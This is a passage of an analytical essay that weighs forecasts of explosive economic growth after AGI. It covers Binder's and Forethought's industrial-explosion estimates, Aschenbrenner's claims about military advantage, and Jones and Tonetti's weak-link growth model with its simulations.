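The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already consists largely of heavy industry. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and has few of the machine tools needed to build robots, so Binder also models the transition. Electricity generation expands slowly because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. In the model, it doubles in about four years (19% a year), then again in another two (about 41% a year). The model assumes AGI and capable robots from the start, so explosive growth would begin several years after full automation became technically possible.

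Energy is a constraint in those first years, mainly because the mines, smelters and factories where the robots work use so much power. Each robot draws only about a kilowatt. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Humanoid output would reach that level in about four years if it kept growing fivefold a year from roughly 50,000, but few industries sustain that growth rate once they are large.

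Chips could be a tighter limit. Critics doubt that anyone could double production of the most advanced chips every year, because the supply chain is complex and new factories take a long time to build. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could spend much more on them and start building factories earlier, but he concedes that he hasn't studied the industry in detail. His tables average whole industries, so they would not show a shortage of one specialised machine. Such a shortage might appear only after several doublings, or affect advanced chips much more than older kinds.

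Binder makes a strong case that physical production could double in a year or two under full automation, but he gives much less reason to think that full automation will happen. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but offer "very little about its likelihood".

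### From human hands to nanotechnology

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a first stage, before good robots exist, in which AI directs human workers in real time through phones and sensors. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output and, through better organisation, triple firms' productivity. People who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these gains multiply to about tenfold. The estimate assumes that average workers and firms can catch up with the best and that the gains don't overlap, and it leaves out the extra machines that twice as many workers would need. A smaller gain seems more likely, but even a doubling would help to build the first robots.

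Autonomous robot factories come next, with an estimated initial doubling time of about a year. One estimate divides American manufacturing's $5.4 trillion of physical capital by its yearly value added of $2.6 trillion. This gives a doubling time of about two years, which better management by AI might halve. The other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but the need to build new factories raises this to a year or two, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about a year. The agreement with Binder's estimate is only partly independent, because he and a colleague suggested the first method.

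In the last stage, tiny machines assemble materials, and the stock of machines doubles in days or weeks. This estimate relies on a comparison with animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they grow from ready-made food and don't have to produce everything in a modern economy.

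Forethought also estimates that robots would double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. To go from doubling every year to doubling every week, the growth rate would have to double nearly six times. If each of those increases took one doubling of the robot stock, the stock would grow about 50-fold. With three doublings each it would grow about 140,000-fold, and with five, nearly 400 million-fold. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the Earth could support enough robots to reach weekly doublings, but they have no reliable data on how robot costs fall as production grows. They call the piece a rough research note, and doublings in days or weeks are best read as a guess at what physics might allow.

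### Hacking and new weapons

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming military power through hacking, new weapons and mass production. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of one to three years, or perhaps even a few months, would be decisive.

Hacking could come first because it needs no factories. Binder notes that the US government has already put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of the model's hacking abilities. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent AIs might shut down an enemy's forces before anyone had deployed these AIs widely. But in an earlier chapter, he limits the claim to "undefended" systems. A rival could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses, disconnect important equipment, or repair it after an attack. Hacking is therefore most dangerous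 when combined with an attack that exploits the confusion.

Aschenbrenner compares the advantage that superintelligence would give in new weapons to the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at the old pace. If research went only three times as fast, the same lead would equal six to nine years. The comparison also assumes that the leader has turned its inventions into working weapons. The coalition's guided bombs and better tank sights were already in service, whereas a new design must still be tested and produced, and troops must be trained to use it.

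### What a production lead is worth

In an industrial explosion, the leader out-produces its rival by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead gives four times the production. In his slowest case, where output doubles every 2.2 years, the same lead gives 1.9 times the production.

| Lead | Doubling every 2.2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months |
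|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.9 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 years | 2.6 times | 8 times | 64 times |

These ratios apply when both countries start with equal industries and the follower later grows just as fast. Early in the transition, the advantage would be smaller. If energy production took four years to double, a country with a two-year lead would produce 1.4 times as much energy as the follower. Output that goes into drones can't go into more factories, so a country that arms early gives up some of its growth.

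Aschenbrenner claims that within a decade at most, the leader's GDP would "trounce" everyone else's. If two countries started with equal economies and one grew 30% a year while the other grew 2%, the first economy would be eleven times as large after ten years. But if the second country also began growing at 30% after two years, the first economy would be only 1.6 times as large. A production lead therefore becomes overwhelming only if growth is very fast or the follower's growth never speeds up.

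A rival with more industry could cancel the lead. If it began with twice the leader's capacity, the leader would need one doubling time to catch up. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Aschenbrenner writes that in a decade China built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks it might outbuild the United States in the largest AI data centres. A US lead in software might therefore bring little or no lead in production. The leader could respond by reinvesting more of its output or by relying on better weapons instead of more of them.

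### Nuclear deterrence and stolen models

A country with far fewer tanks and drones can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove this threat. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%, but at that rate three nuclear missiles would still have got through.

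An attacker would need to find and stop nearly all of a rival's weapons at the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. Meanwhile, the rival could build more missiles, hide them better or threaten to strike before the defences were ready. Thousands of interceptors per missile would improve the attacker's odds, but only after the factories had multiplied, which would give the rival years of warning. A lead of a few months might therefore cause a dangerous crisis without giving the leader safe dominance. Aschenbrenner recognises part of this danger and writes that new technology could repeatedly upset deterrence.

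The lead might not last. Aschenbrenner says that security at American AI labs was so poor in 2024 that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even a finished model. China could then start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking fewer precautions, reach superintelligence first. He proposes securing the labs, which might preserve a lead of two years instead of two months. If theft cut the lead to two months and production doubled every year, the leader would produce only 12% more than China. China would still need chips, electricity and robots to use the model, but it already produces robots on a large scale.

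## The objection that the slowest tasks hold back growth

The models of explosive growth and Binder's doubling times assume full automation. Many economists expect some essential tasks to resist automation for decades. They call these tasks weak links because their slow improvement limits total output. A standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, no matter how well its other parts worked.

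### How weak links limit output

Suppose a bakery spends half its money on baking and half on delivery. A new machine makes baking free and unlimited, but the bakery still has the same drivers and vans. How much more bread it can sell depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks, written σ. If σ is zero, the bakery delivers no more than before and the extra loaves go to waste. If σ is 0.3, sales rise by 35%, perhaps because no van leaves half empty. Sales double if σ is 0.5 and grow eightfold if it is 0.75. If σ is one or more, sales can grow without limit, because enough baking can make up for any shortage of delivery.

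For an economy with many tasks, economists write

*Y* = (Σ α<sub>i</sub>*Y*<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

where *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task *i* and α<sub>i</sub> is its importance. When σ is below one, the exponent inside the bracket is negative, so a task in unlimited supply adds nothing to the sum. The scarce tasks then determine total output.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, uses computers to show that the slowest tasks hold back growth in practice. He notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

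### Aschenbrenner's answer

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the economists' model "correct". His example is that automating 80% of the work people did in 1800 didn't make growth explode, because everyone moved into the other 20%, which became the bottleneck. The intelligence explosion he predicts avoids this problem because it needs machines to do only one job, AI research, and he thinks they can do all of it.

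An industrial explosion also depends on physical work, where any task could be a weak link that slows the rest. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics, after which no essential task would need a person. He therefore accepts the economists' logic but disagrees about how long the weak links will last. If solving robotics took twenty years instead of a few, the economists' model would describe the economy until then.

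### Jones and Tonetti's model

The most detailed attempt to measure weak links is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. They cite Aschenbrenner among the writers who consider explosive growth possible, and they warn that their own numbers may change. Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, contains the full model.

In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the economy gains only later, as machines keep improving quickly while people hardly improve at all. Jones and Tonetti estimate that from 1950 to 2023, the productivity of machines in American business grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the remaining tasks. They also calculate that if machines had improved just as fast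 but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, would have been lost.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the average elasticity between capital and labour in one review of the literature. More recent estimates are 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. As further evidence, they note that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously.

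The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's work is its measure of automation, which they called the key "weak link" in their results in the January version. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people would shrink to 0.1 points, and automation would explain little of past growth.

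### What unlimited machines would add

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti set *s* at one third, which is half of what workers earn. The formula gives 1.19, which they report as a gain of 18%.

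This result is sensitive to σ. The January version used σ = 0.5 and found a gain of 50%, in a passage quoted by MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*. A later estimate by Jones assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs but puts the gain at only 19%, which is what the formula gives at σ = 0.2. The estimate appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published his essay.

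The formula keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, so it does not count displaced workers, such as programmers and accountants, who move into those jobs. If all of them moved and did the work equally well, the number of people in those jobs would double, and the 19% gain would become 48%. If machines and buildings also doubled to equip them, output would be 2.4 times its starting level.

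Moving workers matters even more when few tasks remain. Suppose that people do every task at first, that all tasks are equally important, and that machines then take over most of them with unlimited productivity. If 5% of tasks still need people, everyone can move into that 5%, which puts twenty times as much labour on each. The exponent in the formula rises from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, the results are:

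| Tasks that still need people | Output if freed workers stay idle | Yearly growth if this takes ten years | Output if freed workers move | Yearly growth if this takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 3% | 2.7 times | 10% |
| 20% | 2.0 times | 7% | 10 times | 26% |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 14% | 72 times | 53% |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 22% | 720 times | 93% |

These figures, like Erdil and Besiroglu's similar ones for partial automation, are upper limits on the level of output, and actual output may fall short of them because many programmers would make poor electricians. But an economy that approached even the lower limits within a decade would grow very fast during that time.

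The 20% row also helps explain Aschenbrenner's historical example. A tenfold rise in output over two centuries is growth of only 1.2% a year, so automation on that scale needn't cause an explosion if it happens slowly.

Binder makes a similar argument without the formula. If people must still do one task in twenty, he writes, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because workers freed from the other nineteen can do the remaining one. His figure corresponds to an elasticity of zero, the least favourable case. He also expects the change to draw people into factories at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers.

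The 72-fold and 20-fold figures are too high for today's economy because machines already do much of the work. If they did 81% of tasks in 2023, as ChatGPT estimated, reducing the human share from 19% to 5% would multiply output by at most about 8.5. An increase that large over ten years would still mean growth of about 24% a year.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let workers move to the tasks not yet automated, so they are a better test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. In these simulations, higher output funds more research, which improves machines, and the improved machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The returns to research are one third, as in Bloom's estimate.

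The first simulation assumes that automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people.

The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If every task can eventually be automated, income becomes infinite around 2060, so growth must pass 30% in the 2040s or 2050s. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

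Later versions show somewhat faster growth. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the computer case, while the case that follows past patterns hardly changes. The 13% rate is still less than half of Aschenbrenner's 30%, and it comes late in the period when he expects the explosion.

The slower simulation's long-run results are much less certain than those for its first decades. Growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, because the feedback between automation and research has a strength of 0.95, just below the 1 at which growth would explode. At a strength of 0.90, it would settle at 9%. A small error in measuring past automation could therefore mean that growth would explode, though slowly, instead of settling at a fixed rate.

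If 3% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their work. But by the earlier calculation, output could first rise about 18-fold. These tasks would therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large industrial expansion.

### How fast machines will take over tasks

The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is mostly about the speed of automation. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, reducing the human share from 19% to 5% would take almost 80 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 32. Doing it in ten years would require machines to take over about 13% of the remaining tasks each year, about eight times the historical rate.

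The blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI could take over many tasks at once because it has become general-purpose. A combine harvester can only harvest, but a robot that learns as people do could do many kinds of work. Once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks stops mattering. The blogger expects such robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Data ending between 2017 and 2023 would show little sign of this change.

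Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030, AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. An industrial explosion could do without kindergarten teachers but not electricians. Tesla's trouble with robot hands makes 2030 look too early for rewiring old buildings, though new factories could have wiring that is easier for robots to install.

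Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that little in the model is specific to AI. The model treats all new ideas as one stock that improves machines across every task in a fixed pattern. But companies would direct research at the tasks holding them back, because those would be the most profitable to automate. This is a strong objection, since Jones and Tonetti's own reasoning implies that improving weak links earns high returns.

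Coey also suggests that AI could make research more productive, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work, and that the model should include digital workers whose number grows with investment. Adding digital workers would change the model less than it seems, because the model already lets machines replace people completely at any task. Its results depend on how soon machines can do the hardest tasks. Coey concedes that proposing changes is much easier than building a better model.

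Neither reply offers a measured rate of automation to replace ChatGPT's. Past data probably underestimate how fast a general-purpose technology would spread across tasks, but the critics' dates assume that progress in AI will extend to physical work, where reliability is still a problem for robots.

### Physical output and GDP

Binder's claim is about physical production, not GDP. To calculate GDP growth, statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Goods that machines make in huge quantities become cheap, so their share can fall. If the output of robot-made goods doubled every year but their share of spending fell to 5%, they would add only about five percentage points a year to GDP growth. Services that people want from other people would take up a growing share of spending. Binder agrees that this effect, which economists call cost disease, is real.

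The gap between physical output and GDP would be smaller if owners spent most of their income on more machines, because physical goods would then remain a large share of GDP. Military power depends more on physical output than on GDP, and a shortage of babysitters would not stop a country from building drones. Weak links within heavy industry would still matter, because a drone factory needs chips, electricity and repairs.

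Jones points out that weak links could also make AI more dangerous before it makes people much richer. Damaging one essential link can stop a whole chain, so an AI that is very good at hacking could cause great harm while most of the economy still depends on people. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that hacking could be an early source of power.

### Regulation, demand and adoption

Binder argues that regulation would only delay an industrial explosion, because the profits would be enormous and almost any country could host the factories. If one American state banned them, its neighbours would benefit, and if the United States held back, China could gain a much larger industrial base. This argument is weaker for the first few years, when a small number of countries would make most of the chips and robots and could restrict their sale.

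A lack of demand is unlikely to stop growth early. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on governments' demand for weapons, owners' wish to keep expanding, and new products.

Slow adoption is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's dates. Binder calls a few years' delay "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for his own claim, which has no date, but not for Aschenbrenner's. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) that the gains from AI depend on both how many steps in a workflow it can do and whether those steps are next to each other. An AI that handles five steps in a row probably saves more time than one that hands the work back to a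 person after every step. Better AI can therefore bring small or uneven gains until companies reorganise their work.

Economists also disagree about whether a shortage of ideas limits growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study in which Teresa Fort and her co-authors examined more than four decades of company data and found that ideas are not getting harder to find. Companies still turn research into growth about as well as before, but something else is slowing all of them down. EIG suggests that new methods spread slowly between firms, that the labour force is growing more slowly, and that large companies use political connections to keep out competitors. If Fort's team is right, research has better returns than Bloom estimated, which helps the case for explosive growth. But even a large number of AI discoveries might add little to growth until companies could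 use them. Machines that replace workers would ease the labour shortage but not the other two problems.

The best-known low forecast is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), where the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Binder criticises a Nobel laureate's forecast of about this size for essentially assuming that AI would keep its 2023 abilities. Since then, AI has produced original proofs of long-standing open problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it never covered full automation.

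Economic data have changed much less than AI has. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* concludes that nobody can yet be certain whether AI is affecting productivity across the economy. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* predicts that lasting effects will take years to appear, as they did with earlier technologies. The lack of a clear effect so far is consistent with both Aschenbrenner's timetable and Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, in which growth barely changes before 2040. Growth of 6% in 2030 would be strong evidence against the slower simulation, but growth of 2% that year would not yet refute Aschenbrenner.
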